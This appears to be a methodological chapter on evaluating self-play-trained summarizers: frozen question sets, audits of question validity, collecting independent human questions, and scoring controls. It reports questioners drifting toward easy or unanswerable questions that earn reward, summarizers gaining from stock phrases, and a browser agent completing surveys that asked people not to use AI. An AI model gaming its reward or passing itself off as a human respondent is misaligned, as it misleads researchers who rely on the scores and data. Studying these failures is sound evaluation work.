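The live training score uses questions that change from step to step, so the first task is to create fixed sets of questions. This requires saving copies of the questioner (snapshots) and the summarizer (checkpoints) at the same regular intervals during training, along with every question and its answer key, including those the validity check rejected. After training, each questioner snapshot writes a set of questions about the same collection of documents, which neither model has trained on, and these sets stay fixed. Every summarizer checkpoint, including the untrained one, then summarizes those documents under the same length limit, and the same reader answers every set of questions using each checkpoint's summaries.

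### Why the live score is not a measurement

The table below gives invented coverage scores, in percent, for two training runs. The live scores, in bold, measure each checkpoint on the questions the generator produced at that point in training.

| Questions from | Run A, checkpoint 1 | Run A, checkpoint 2 | Run B, checkpoint 1 | Run B, checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1 | **50** | 60 | **50** | 50 |
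| Snapshot 2 | 40 | **50** | 62 | **62** |

In run A, the live score stays at 50 even though the summarizer improved by ten points on both sets, because the questions became harder. In run B, the live score rises by twelve points although the summarizer didn't improve. The questioner had drifted towards easier questions, perhaps because those pass the validity check more often. The questions are the same only when scores are compared along a row, within one run.

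Run A's pattern is common in self-play. In *π-Play*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a "student" to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, against an "examiner" that wrote the questions. They sampled 2,000 questions from the examiner at each of three points in training and measured the accuracy of three versions of the student.

| Examiner's questions from | Untrained model | Student at step 50 | Student at step 100 |
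|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Step 100 | 27.0 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| Step 150 | 22.9 | 45.1 | 53.3 |

The step-50 student's accuracy fell from 57.1 to 45.1 on successive question sets, although the model itself did not change. Scoring each student only on the questions from its own step would give 57.1 and then 57.3, wrongly suggesting that training had stalled. On the step-150 questions, which came later than both students, accuracy rose from 45.1 for the step-50 student to 53.3 for the later one. The total gain over the untrained model was nearly the same on each set (30.9, 30.3 and 30.4 points), so the gain on a fixed set is a much better number to report than any single score.

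The live score is even less informative when the questioner's reward peaks at a success rate of 50%, because training then pushes the score towards that value. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a solver on mathematics problems in this way and froze 200 questions from each of five rounds. On each set, the version of the solver it was written for got between 47.0% and 50.5% right, with no upward trend across rounds. But the final solver scored 10 to 13 points higher than the untrained model on every set.

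The full grid can also show when a summarizer starts omitting facts it used to include. If it drops dates to make room for doses, its later checkpoints will do worse on early question sets that were mostly about dates, but the live score might not show this decline.

A fixed model's accuracy can fall from one question set to the next because the questions became harder or because more of the answer keys are wrong, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their questions became harder. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) gives some reason to think the increase in difficulty is real. It studied a self-play method for coding tasks that validates its answers by running the code, and later questions were harder there too. Answers to questions about documents can't be validated this way, so someone has to read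 the questions.

### The audit

An auditor takes a sample from each frozen set and makes five checks, in this order.

| Check | Example of a problem, from the refrigerator notice |
|---|---|
| Does the source answer the question? | "What did the refrigerator cost?" |
| Is the key right? | "Which vaccine must staff discard?", with the key "flu" |
| Is it a repeat? | "On what night did the refrigerator fail?" and "When did the cooling unit break down?" |
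| What type of question is it? | Nearly all the questions ask for dates and numbers |
| Which part of the document does it concern? | No question concerns the last sentence |

The order matters because an unanswerable question has no right key, and a hundred different unanswerable questions shouldn't count as variety.

### Unanswerable questions and wrong keys

The validity rate logged during training may be very weak evidence that the source documents support the questions. In *SPICE* (2025), a self-play method that writes questions from documents, a question counts as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues had two models write questions and other requests about three document collections, then had a model look for a supporting passage in the source. It found one for 70.9% to 95.5% of the requests,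 depending on the collection and the size of the writing model. Those writing models had no adversarial training, so a question generator's support rate might start in roughly this range.

Training can make a question generator produce many more invalid questions. In *R-Zero* (2025), one model invents mathematics problems and another tries each of them ten times, with its most common answer treated as correct. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran this method and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 problems from each round. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was 49.0% in the tenth. The most common faults were contradictions, problems with no solution, and ambiguity.

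R-Zero's filter, which the R-Zero paper describes as an implicit form of quality control, keeps a problem for training only if a middling share of the attempts agree. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the filter made the fifth round worse, since only 27.64% of the problems it kept were valid. It removes clear, easy problems because every attempt gives the same answer, but keeps ambiguous ones because their split answers make them look usefully hard. Still, removing the filter lowered R-Zero's average mathematics score from 49.07 to 47.35, probably because the solver learns nothing from problems that are far too easy.

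To find out whether the invalid problems did harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. Both contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The solver averaged 46.54 with the invalid problems and 49.91 with the repaired ones. A much stronger model wrote the repairs, so some of the difference may come from other improvements to the problems.

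The keys also got worse. The R-Zero paper compared them with GPT-4o's answers and found 79% were right after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. An auditor should therefore have the judge answer each question from the source before seeing the key, and send every disagreement to a person. A person should also check some of the agreements, because different models often give the same wrong answer.

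Flawed questions and wrong answer keys are easy to confuse, but a well-formed question can still have a wrong key. In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write and solve mathematics problems. Human annotators found flaws in more than half of its early problems but in only 3 of 50 at the end of training. Yet when Kwan and colleagues compared the keys for 300 problems with GPT-5's majority answers, only 70.82% matched.

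OpenSIR also shows the downside of seeking harder problems. Its default settings reward only problems on which at least half of the model's attempts agree. Lowering that threshold to a tenth made the problems somewhat harder, with GPT-5's solve rate falling from 89.82% to 78.31%, but the share of matching keys fell much further, from 70.82% to 42.31%. The trained model's mathematics score dropped from 29.57 to 25.97.

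None of these groups trained a summarizer, and most of them worked on mathematics, where the model makes up the problem and there is no source to check it against. Having a source document should make invalid questions easier to catch. But every draft fails an unanswerable question that the validity check misses, so the plain questioner objective favors such questions more strongly than does R-Zero's reward, which peaks when the attempts split evenly.

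### Repeats

Counting distinct wordings is a poor way to measure variety. R-Zero penalizes problems that share many words with others in the same batch. Li, Huang and colleagues grouped 200 of its fifth-round problems by what they asked for, and the three largest groups made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero's word-overlap method had split the largest group across 22 clusters. The share of the five largest groups rose from 17.0% in the first round to 69.0% in the fifth.

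Li, He and colleagues describe two ways in which questions can look more diverse than they are. In a "surface diversity illusion", problems differ in wording but not in substance, as when one counts chickens and rabbits and another counts cars and wheels. In a "local diversity illusion", each batch is varied but repeats problems from earlier batches. In R-Zero, the penalty for repetition fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but the share of new problems that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

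R-Diverse translates each problem into a short program that would solve it, compares the programs, and penalizes similarity to anything in a memory of past rounds. The share of repeats then fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory penalty and the replay of old problems lowered the final mathematics average by 2.97 points, and comparing the problems' wording instead of their programs lowered it by 2.09.

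OpenSIR rewards each new problem for its distance in meaning from the nearest earlier one. Without that reward, the number of distinct mathematical concepts in its problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328. The trained model's average score fell from 29.57 to 26.84 in mathematics and from 17.02 to 14.52 in general reasoning, so repetition seems to have hurt its performance outside mathematics too.

More variety isn't always better. Li, Huang and colleagues built a version of self-play that compares each problem with eight others from its batch and withholds the reward if any of them match. Doubling the comparisons to sixteen cut the share of problems in the five largest groups from 30.0% to 16.8% in the fourth round, but the solver did worse in every round. They suspect that the stricter rule also suppressed harder variants of familiar problems. With a summarizer, there is also the risk that a questioner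 that must keep asking new questions about a short document will soon have only minor details left to ask about, such as 7 a.m.

Two questions about the same document are repeats if the same fact answers both. The audit should compare the current snapshot's questions with those from earlier snapshots as well as with each other, since a check within one snapshot would miss a question generator that cycles back to earlier questions.

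Falling entropy, which means that a model's next word is becoming more predictable, can be an early warning that the questions are becoming less varied. In coding experiments by Chae and colleagues, a single model wrote and solved the tasks, and its entropy fell during training. It fell more slowly when they stopped training the model to write tasks. Entropy is very easy to log, but steady entropy doesn't prove that the questions are varied, because the generator can keep rewording the same few.

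### Types and passages

Counting the questions of each type estimates the questioner's shares, the $g_t$ in the earlier identity. The types should make sense to the summary's users and must also fit the human questions later.

*CasePlay* (2026) is closer to summarization than the mathematics studies because its questioner writes about documents, in this case medical case reports. When the questioner was given only the full report, 64.5% of its questions were about the diagnosis. A summarizer trained against such a questioner would earn little reward for mentioning side effects or how the patient did afterwards. To correct the imbalance, *CasePlay* lists up to four clinical points in each report before training and assigns them to the questioner in turn, which gave a more even mix of questions.

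The last check is to trace each question to the passage that answers it. When SPICE's method ran on the same medical reports, its questions soon stopped drawing on new passages, and together they covered only a third of the text. With CasePlay's assigned points, that share rose to 42%. Alimaskina and colleagues generated far more questions and eventually covered at least three quarters of the text in each collection, but most of that coverage came from the early questions. With any one style of prompt, many passages supported either no questions or at least five.

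Layout also affects which passages the questions are about. Alimaskina and colleagues placed a banner above an unremarkable paragraph, announcing it as the most important passage in the excerpt. The share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content was the same. Fragments of web-page code scattered through the documents drew between 53% and 85% of all questions, averaged over six models. Assigning each question a particular sentence in advance reduced this to between 17% and 53%. An auditor who finds questions about page headers or leftover code should clean the documents before concluding that the question generator is at fault.

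Wang and colleagues instruct SummQ's quiz writers to cover the whole document, but only counting the questions about each segment can confirm that a quiz does. Some segments, such as the reference list, can go without questions because a summary doesn't need to cover them.

### How many questions to sample, and who should judge them

Two hundred questions per snapshot, the number Li, Huang and colleagues used, is a sensible default for the first four checks. If 76.5% of 200 questions are valid, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 82%. At 39.5%, it runs from 33% to 46%. A sample of this size can therefore detect a large drop in the valid share, but not a drop of five points. If 47 of 50 questions are valid, the interval runs from 84% to 98%.

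These intervals assume independent questions, so the sample should include only one or two per document. Five snapshots, including the first and last, are enough to see a trend. Separate samples from before and after the validity filter are also useful, given what R-Zero's filter did. Checking which passages the questions cover requires a different sample, with all the questions about perhaps twenty documents, because one question from each of 200 documents cannot show which passages have no questions.

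A model can do the first check of the questions, but it should not be one from the training loop. Li, Huang and colleagues told R-Zero's solvers to reject invalid problems, but over ten rounds the solvers rejected only 10% to 26% of them. A solver trained specifically for this task rejected 86% by the tenth round. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid problems, was 72.9%, so it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. A checker this strict could distort the mix of questions, especially if most of the valid ones it rejects require inference.

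People should then judge at least 50 randomly chosen questions per snapshot, plus every question on which two model judges disagree. Two people who know the subject should independently judge each question. Neither they nor the models should know which snapshot a question came from. Kwan and colleagues arranged this by giving annotators mixed sets of five problems, each from a different source.

### Acting on the result

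If many questions fail, the whole grid should be rescored using only those that passed. The summarizer may still have improved despite the bad questions. In the rerun of R-Zero, about a quarter of the first round's problems were invalid, yet the solver's average rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, before falling to 34.60 by the tenth.

If nearly all the questions pass and the scores still rise along the rows, then changing difficulty, unanswerable questions and wrong keys cannot explain the gain. The rise is then a proper measure of the own-family gain, meaning that the summarizer has become better at supplying what this questioner tests for, at least to this reader. The audit provides $g_t$ but not $h_t$, the mix of questions that people would ask, and a varied set of sound questions can still be about things that few people need. The question about 7 a.m., for example, would always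 pass the audit because it has an answer in the source, a correct key and no duplicate.

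## Collecting independent human questions

The only way to find out what people would ask is to collect their questions. Several research groups have collected questions about documents, mostly to test question-answering systems. Their designs differ most in what people saw before writing their questions.

### What the question writer sees

With the refrigerator notice as the source, four nurses might ask quite different things:

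| What the nurse has seen | A question the nurse might ask |
|---|---|
| The title, "Vaccine refrigerator failure" | Which vaccines can we still use? |
| The title and a highlight about the measles vaccine | Is the flu vaccine all right? |
| The full notice | When can we stop logging the temperature? |
| Nothing, because the question came up at work | Can I give the flu shots booked for this morning? |

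*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) describes Qasper, a collection of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. Twenty-five students and freelancers who regularly read such papers wrote the questions. They could search for papers that interested them, but saw only the titles and abstracts, and had to ask things that the abstract did not answer but the paper probably did.

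Questions like these show where a summary leaves out what an interested reader wants to know next. But the writer can't ask about anything unexpected. A nurse who knows only that the refrigerator failed has no reason to ask about logging the backup unit's temperature. Writers who have little information also resort to generic questions. Dasigi and colleagues sorted 200 Qasper questions and found that a third, such as "What datasets do they use?", would suit most papers in the field.

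Qasper excludes questions that the abstract answers. An abstract usually gives the main result, so Qasper should contain very few questions about main results. A summary that repeated the abstract would score close to zero, and a summarizer that dropped the main result to make room for the names of datasets would seem to have improved. A summarizer test based on this design should show question writers only the title and let them ask about anything.

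*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) has the same gap. It collected about 120,000 questions on CNN articles from crowdworkers who saw only the headline and the editors' highlights, and it rejected questions that shared many words with the highlights. Hiding the article seems to have produced more demanding questions. In samples of 1,000, 33.9% of NewsQA's questions required inference or combining several sentences, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD, where crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. News and encyclopedia articles differ in other ways too, so the design may not explain all of this difference. Because highlights are already a summary, questions based on them can reveal missing background and consequences, but will rarely reveal that a summary left out the main event.

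People who have read the whole document can ask about things that no title would suggest, such as a caveat in the last paragraph. But they are no longer in the position of someone who relies on a summary, and they may ask about whatever the text happens to mention, in the text's own words. Their questions therefore depend heavily on the instructions and the pay. For *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), 22 writers read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each. Writers earned a bonus for every question that most people got wrong with 45 seconds to answer but right with unlimited time. This bonus produces good tests of careful reading, but for testing omission it has the same weakness as the questioner's reward, because it rewards difficulty whether or not anyone needs the answer.

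For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) wanted questions that draw on several parts of a short story. They gave question writers templates and added "What is the plot of the story?" to every set. Such questions can show that a summary omits something developed across the document, but they would not catch a missing date. The templates also give the researchers a lot of influence over which kinds of questions are asked, and the answers, at 75 to 500 words, are much harder to mark than a name or a number.

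Questions that arise in people's work reflect a real need for information. For *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) took questions from peer reviews by experts who had read the submitted paper, and had the papers' authors answer 579 of them. In a sample of 100 questions, 44% were requests to clarify methods or data and 12% were requests to justify a decision. These questions could expose a summary that drops the details a critical reader looks for. But reviewers ask mainly about what a paper left unclear, so their questions are a weak test of whether a summary keeps what the paper explained well. The authors also answered from the published version, which may answer some questions only because they revised the paper in response.

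Patients' questions are harder to use because their records are private. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes ArchEHR-QA, which pairs posts from a public health forum with hospital notes about other patients. The researchers changed details to fit the notes, such as "mother" to "father", but kept the underlying questions. The posts show what patients and their families want to know, such as why surgeons performed an operation. A summary of the notes could easily list the operation without the reason.

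The pairing introduces a bias, because the researchers included a post only if they found notes that might answer it. Questions that hospital notes tend not to answer are therefore rarer in the collection than among patients. Soni and Demner-Fushman also cut irrelevant paragraphs from the notes, so a test of summarization would need the full notes. The collection is also small. It started with 134 cases, and *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the current edition as 20 development and 147 test cases.

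For most summarizers, the main set of questions should come from likely users who see only the title and a sentence about their task, since that is roughly what someone knows before opening a summary. A smaller set from people who have read the whole document can catch omissions that those users would not know to ask about. The test should also include logged questions from real work wherever they exist. Each set needs its own score, because a pooled score would weight each set by its number of questions.

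### A collection procedure

The first step is to recruit people who would use the summaries and to tell them what the summaries would be for. The documents should be the ones used in the audit, so that the human-question gain and the own-family gain are measured on the same summaries.

Dasigi and colleagues paid writers by the hour, about $25 on average, so that nobody earned more by writing more questions. Collecting a few questions from each of many writers is also better than collecting many from a few, because every writer has habits. Pang and colleagues minimized the overlap in writers between QuALITY's training and test portions so that learning one writer's style would not help a model on the test. For the same reason, the people who write questions for a pilot should not write the final set.

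Neither the question writers nor whoever writes their instructions should see any summary under test or any question from the training questioner. NewsQA showed its writers positive and negative examples of questions. If such examples came from the training questioner, writers would probably imitate them, making their questions less independent of it.

People other than the question writers should then answer the questions from the full source, because a writer knows what they meant and may not notice that a question is ambiguous. Each answerer gives a short answer and marks the smallest set of passages that supports it, as Qasper's 51 answerers did. Each question needs more than one answerer. When Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 questions with several answers each, 75.8% of the individual answers were correct, while 98% of the questions had at least one correct answer. For NewsQA, an average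 of 2.73 people answered each question, and another group settled most of the disagreements. After that, at least two people agreed on an answer for 86% of the questions.

Expert answerers need to mark their evidence too. In PeerQA, researchers answered questions about their own papers, and some of their answers included things they knew but had not written in the paper. If the answer key contained those facts, a summary would be penalized for omitting information that was never in the source.

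Before scoring, the collector has to remove questions that can't be answered from the source. These made up about 10% of Qasper, 9.5% of NewsQA and 19% of PeerQA, so a collector should expect to lose roughly 10% to 20% of the questions. People should decide which ones to remove, since a strict model checker can distort the mix of questions.

Requiring a marked passage for every question would delete some questions whose answer is "no". For 3% of Qasper's answerable questions, the answer was "no" and there was no passage to mark, because the paper never mentioned what the question asked about. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reduced Qasper from 5,049 questions to 4,303 by dropping unanswerable, no-evidence and numeric-only items. That is reasonable in a study of search methods, but in a test of omission, dropping the no-evidence and numeric-only items would distort the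 question mix that the human questions are supposed to measure.

Coverage gives the question about the measles vaccine and the question about 7 a.m. the same weight, so someone also has to rate how much each question matters. For ArchEHR-QA, clinicians labelled every sentence of a note as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Raters could give questions the same three grades, with "essential" meaning that a user without the answer might do the wrong thing. The raters should know the user's job, and a question may need a different grade for each kind of user.

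Even experts disagree about what is important. Clinicians who reviewed ArchEHR-QA's 3,450 sentence labels changed 797 of them, and a second reviewer then changed 576. Both times the most common change was from "essential" to "supplementary", which suggests that first ratings tend to be too high. At least two people should therefore rate each question's importance. They have to finish before anyone scores a summary, because a rater who knows that the new summarizer leaves out times of day can easily decide that times of day don't matter.

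Someone outside the training team should then keep the questions, answers, evidence and ratings private. Pang and colleagues published QuALITY's test questions but kept the answers private and scored submissions themselves. For a summarizer, the questions should be private too, because they show what a summary ought to include. The trainers need a separate set for choosing between checkpoints, and even a private set becomes less useful each time someone uses its results to make a decision.

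Independent human questions are not very expensive to collect. QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, including the questions that failed validation, so 500 questions at that price would cost about $4,550. Clinicians or engineers would charge more than freelance writers, and a test needs more questions to detect a smaller gain.

### How independence is lost

If writers paste the document into a chatbot and copy its questions, the human question set will contain a model's questions. In the earlier invented example, the summarizer gained 13.8 points on its own questioner's questions and 6.6 on human ones. If 8% of the supposedly human questions came from a chatbot whose questions cover the same things as the questioner's, the measured gain on human questions would rise only to 7.2 points. If 84% did, it would rise to 12.6 points, and the transfer ratio would appear to be above 0.9 instead of 0.48.

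Those two shares come from a survey reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Xu and Malkin paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and logged their typing, copying and pasting. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted to using a model. On the standard version of the survey, these criteria flagged 8% of 50 people recruited through Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using a model. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used one, so both figures are estimates.

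On Prolific, the flagged share was 8% without a request to agree not to use AI and zero with one, but the groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired. In that group, 29.4% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% sent no typing data, which suggests they had tampered with the page. Reading the answers helps but misses cases, as two raters judged 11 of the people flagged by the logs to be genuine.

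Software agents that operate a web browser make the logs less reliable. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Claude's agent filled in forms without triggering any paste events. But it refused all 30 times the survey asked for human answers. Gemini's agent refused every survey. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of the 30 surveys that asked people not to use AI.

People may be more tempted to use a chatbot when writing questions about a long document than when answering a survey, because they would otherwise have to read the document. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. For a few dozen expert writers, recording or a supervised session seems worthwhile, since the test depends on who wrote the questions. Otherwise, the minimum is to avoid Mechanical Turk, ask writers not to use AI, ask them afterwards whether they did, and log any pasting.

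Editing can also make questions less independent, even when honest people wrote them. Reviewers' questions are often full of errors or make no sense outside the review, so Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model rewrite those in PeerQA as clean, self-contained questions. People then removed about 30% of the rewritten questions, including those with errors from the rewriting. The final questions average 20.2 tokens, compared with 10.2 in Qasper, and Baumgärtner and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the rewriting. Most stayed close to the originals in meaning, but wording can also affect a summarizer's test results. A model asked to tidy up "Do I need to check anything tonight?" might return "How often must nurses log the backup unit's temperature?", which restores the phrase the summarizer learned to use. If a question needs editing, a person should do it and keep the original.

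Filtering by a model changes the mix of questions, even if it leaves the wording of the remaining ones unchanged. *ReCoRD* (2018), a reading test based on news articles, removed questions that the best reading models of the time could easily answer. Pang and colleagues chose not to use models to select for difficulty, partly because it might make QuALITY less useful for testing a full range of models. For testing a summarizer, it is more dangerous to remove questions that a model fails to answer when given the source. If the model is from the questioner's family, the filter keeps the questions that family handles well, which moves the human-question gain towards the own-family gain.

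A public question set may already be in the training data of the summarizer, the questioner or the reader. Qasper, for example, has been public since 2021. A summarizer that has seen it may have learned what its writers tend to ask, and a reader may remember the answers. Wang, Pang and colleagues note earlier findings that models could answer some long-form question sets without looking at the documents. They also note that SQuALITY's answers had never been on the web, but the answers became public when the dataset was published. Public sets are good for rehearsing the procedure, but the test itself needs new questions, preferably about documents written after the models' training data ends.

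### How model questions differ from people's

All this effort is unnecessary if models ask what people would ask. The available comparisons suggest that they don't, although each is narrow.

*AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written and model-generated clarifying questions, which a search system asks to find out what a user means by a vague query. The human-written questions averaged 9.7 words. Those from one GPT-based method, which lists aspects of the topic and then writes a question about each, averaged 23.5. But a simpler GPT baseline averaged 10.7, so length depends heavily on how the model is prompted. Of the human questions, 17.9% asked for confirmation, compared with 0.6% to 7.0% for the four model-based methods.

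Human raters found the human questions the least helpful of the five sets. A coverage test should still use human questions, because it needs the ones people actually ask, including clumsy ones. A more serious limitation is that clarifying questions are about the user's wishes, not a document, so none of these figures can stand in for a summarizer's question mix.

In *LLMs in the Classroom*, Witsken, Crk and Gultepe (2025) used real quizzes and exams in an operating-systems course with 25 students. The instructor wrote 32 questions, and ChatGPT wrote counterparts on the same topics for 24 of them. ChatGPT's questions averaged 0.21 on a measure of closeness in meaning to the course textbook, while the instructor's averaged 0.14. If the question generator used in training also stays closer to its source than people do, a summarizer can raise its score by keeping the source's phrasing.

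The study involved one course, one instructor and one model, and ChatGPT had probably seen the textbook in training. The averages are taken over 714 student responses, which count each of the 56 questions many times, so the reported statistical significance overstates how certain the difference is. Students scored almost nine points lower on ChatGPT's questions but could not tell which questions it had written, so a set of questions that looks human-written may still produce different scores.

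*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), a study of peer review, is closer to the case of a summarizer because its questions concern whole documents. Experts who didn't know the source of each question judged reviewers' and models' questions about the same papers. A question could earn one point each for requiring thought, citing specific evidence and being tied to the paper's content.

| Source of the questions | Average score out of 3 | Share of words found on the paper's first page |
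|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.57 | 28% |
| o3 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.05 | 55% |

The human questions scored about twice as high as the best model's. However, the models had one prompt and one question per paper, and the scoring favours what makes a good review question. The last column gives reason to avoid simple rules about what models ask, since Qwen relied heavily on the first page but o3 did so less than people did. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 drew too many of their questions from the beginnings and ends of documents, but the test covered only three documents and had no human questions for comparison.

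Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to imitate reviewers' questions. Its questions took on the reviewers' tone and phrasing but were no deeper or better grounded in the paper. Training on human examples is therefore not a reliable way to get a model that generates the questions people ask.

### When model-written questions did better

The main evidence on the other side comes from QAEval, an automatic score for summaries described in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020). A program picks out noun phrases from a human-written reference summary to serve as answers, and a model writes a question for each. Another model then tries to answer the questions from the summary under test.

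The three researchers tested what they lost by having a model write the questions instead of an expert. One of them wrote 801 questions by hand for the answers picked from 20 reference summaries. They then scored summaries from 58 systems with the handwritten questions and with the model's, and compared both sets of scores with expert ratings. The two kinds of question did about equally well on individual summaries of the same material, but the model's were better for ranking the systems by average score. Their rank correlation with the expert ratings was at least 0.05 higher, and the difference exceeded the margins of error once the test included about six sets of source articles.

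In a larger evaluation using only model-written questions, the rank correlation reached 0.91, slightly above the 0.88 of the Pyramid Method, in which people match the facts in two summaries by hand. So model-written questions can rank summarizers very well, and an expert's questions are not necessarily a better measure.

Deutsch and colleagues did not expect this result. Their best guess is that the model's questions were wordier, often copying most of a sentence from the reference, and that the extra keywords helped the answering model find the right place in the summary. The answering model did poorly on these summaries, scoring 52.4 at recognizing whether a text answered a question at all, compared with 92.0 on the Wikipedia questions it was built for. Today's models and human readers should benefit less from extra keywords.

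The experiment also gave the expert no choice about what to ask. Both sets of questions had the same answers, taken from summaries in which people had already decided what mattered. In the question-mix identity, $g_t$ and $h_t$ were equal by design, so the experiment compared almost entirely the wording of the questions. It did not test how a questioner chooses what to ask about, which a training questioner has to do.

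Ranking many systems is also a different task from measuring how much one system improved. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. In this invented example, model-written questions rank the summarizers perfectly and still exaggerate the gain:

| Summarizer | Coverage on human questions | Coverage on the questioner's questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| B | 40.0 | 55.0 |
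| C before training | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| C after training | 56.6 | 78.8 |

The four rows rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1, but C's gain is 6.6 points in one column and 13.8 in the other. A, B and the untrained C could not have adapted to the questions, and neither could QAEval's 58 systems, which had produced their summaries for a 2008 competition. A high correlation across such systems can't show what happens to a score when a system trains on that score.

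Even the ranking becomes less reliable when the systems are close in quality. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compared automatic scores with human judgements for only the best systems in each collection. On two collections, the correlation weakened as fewer systems were included and eventually turned negative, though on another some of the scores did better. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that small differences in a good score should reliably indicate differences in quality, and its results cast doubt on whether existing scores meet that standard. The versions of a summarizer before and after training are likely to be close in quality too.

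## Scoring summaries on the human questions

The experiment compares several versions of the summarizer by their coverage of the human questions. Each version summarizes the same documents, and one reader answers the same questions from every summary. A real gain in coverage may be only a few points, and careless choices about summary length, guessing or marking can produce a difference just as large.

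### The versions to compare

The experiment needs three versions of one model:

- The untrained summarizer, as it was before any training with questions.
- The fixed-list summarizer, trained on questions that the questioner wrote before its own training began.
- The moving-probe summarizer, trained against a questioner that keeps changing (the moving probe).

The human-question gain is the difference in score between the moving-probe summarizer and the untrained one. The test also includes a fixed-list summarizer because training on almost any sensible questions may help. In the question-answering experiments of Yang and colleagues, a frozen questioner produced about half of the gain. If the fixed-list summarizer does as well as the moving-probe one, the adaptive questioner has added work without any benefit.

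Both trained versions should get the same training documents, the same number of updates and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. All three versions then summarize the test documents under the same length limit and for the same reader. The reader should be a model not used in training, because one that was may have adapted to the summarizer.

### Four controls

The table adds four controls to the three versions. The scores are invented, and all the ordinary summaries average 100 words.

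| What the reader gets | Coverage | What the control helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 14% | Answers from general knowledge |
| The moving-probe version's summary of another document | 15% | Gains from style or stock phrases |
| Untrained summary | 52% | |
| Fixed-list summary | 55% | |
| Moving-probe summary | 57% | |
| Untrained summary of 150 words | 60% | Gains that extra length would also bring |
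| The full source | 88% | Low scores caused by bad keys or a weak reader |

The first row is the closed-book baseline, which matters most when the documents cover well-known subjects. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that compress a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model takes in place of words. On 11,313 trivia questions, one model's replies contained the right answer 57.0% of the time with no document and 65.9% with the full text of a relevant passage. A perfect summary of that passage would probably have added at most about nine points. A summary can raise the score much more on questions a model is unlikely to answer correctly without the document, such as those about a clinic's refrigerator.

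Oh and colleagues found that giving a model a compressed passage that belonged to another question, the equivalent of a summary of the wrong document, can raise its score. They also measured how closely the replies to the trivia questions matched the accepted answers word for word. This score was 19.4 with no document, 24.8 with the wrong passage, and 29.9 with the right one. About half of the apparent benefit therefore didn't require the right passage. The wrong passage didn't raise the share of replies that contained the right answer (56.5%, against 57.0% with no document), so it seems mainly to have changed how the model phrased its replies.

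In another of their experiments, a memory containing nothing about the document scored about as well as a real one. The model had to predict details of computer-generated stories after the relevant passage had dropped out of its view, using only a compressed memory of the earlier text. In a second version of the model, one constant vector replaced the content of every story throughout training. On 1,024 test details, accuracy was 13.64% with the real memory and 13.48% with the constant one. When training concentrated on the details themselves, the figures were 16.47% and 16.70%. Yet blanking out the memory made predictions worse in both versions, so a test that only removed the memory would have suggested that its content mattered.

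None of these models could do the story task well, so the result shows why controls matter but is not evidence that compressed memories are useless. On 979 Qasper questions about research papers, the memory's content clearly helped. The word-overlap score was 19.98 with a memory of the paper's relevant passages, 12.54 with a trained constant, and 6.82 with the memory blanked out. But the trained constant, which held no facts from the paper, accounted for 5.7 of the 13.2 points between the best and worst scores.

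A summarizer could gain the same kind of advantage by learning phrases that prompt the reader to answer more often or in the expected form. Its summaries of other documents would still contain those phrases, but not the facts needed to answer the question. This control should therefore be run separately for each version of the summarizer, using that version's summaries of about three other documents per question. If wrong-document summaries scored 20% from the moving-probe version and 15% from the untrained one, much or all of a five-point gain on the correct documents might come from such phrases rather than from omitting less.

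The reader answers 88% of the questions correctly when given the full source, which is a practical ceiling for the summaries' scores. The 12% it misses have wrong answer keys, are too hard for this reader, or come from documents too long for it. Someone should check these questions and correct the keys where necessary, but not delete a question just because the reader missed it.

### Matching the length

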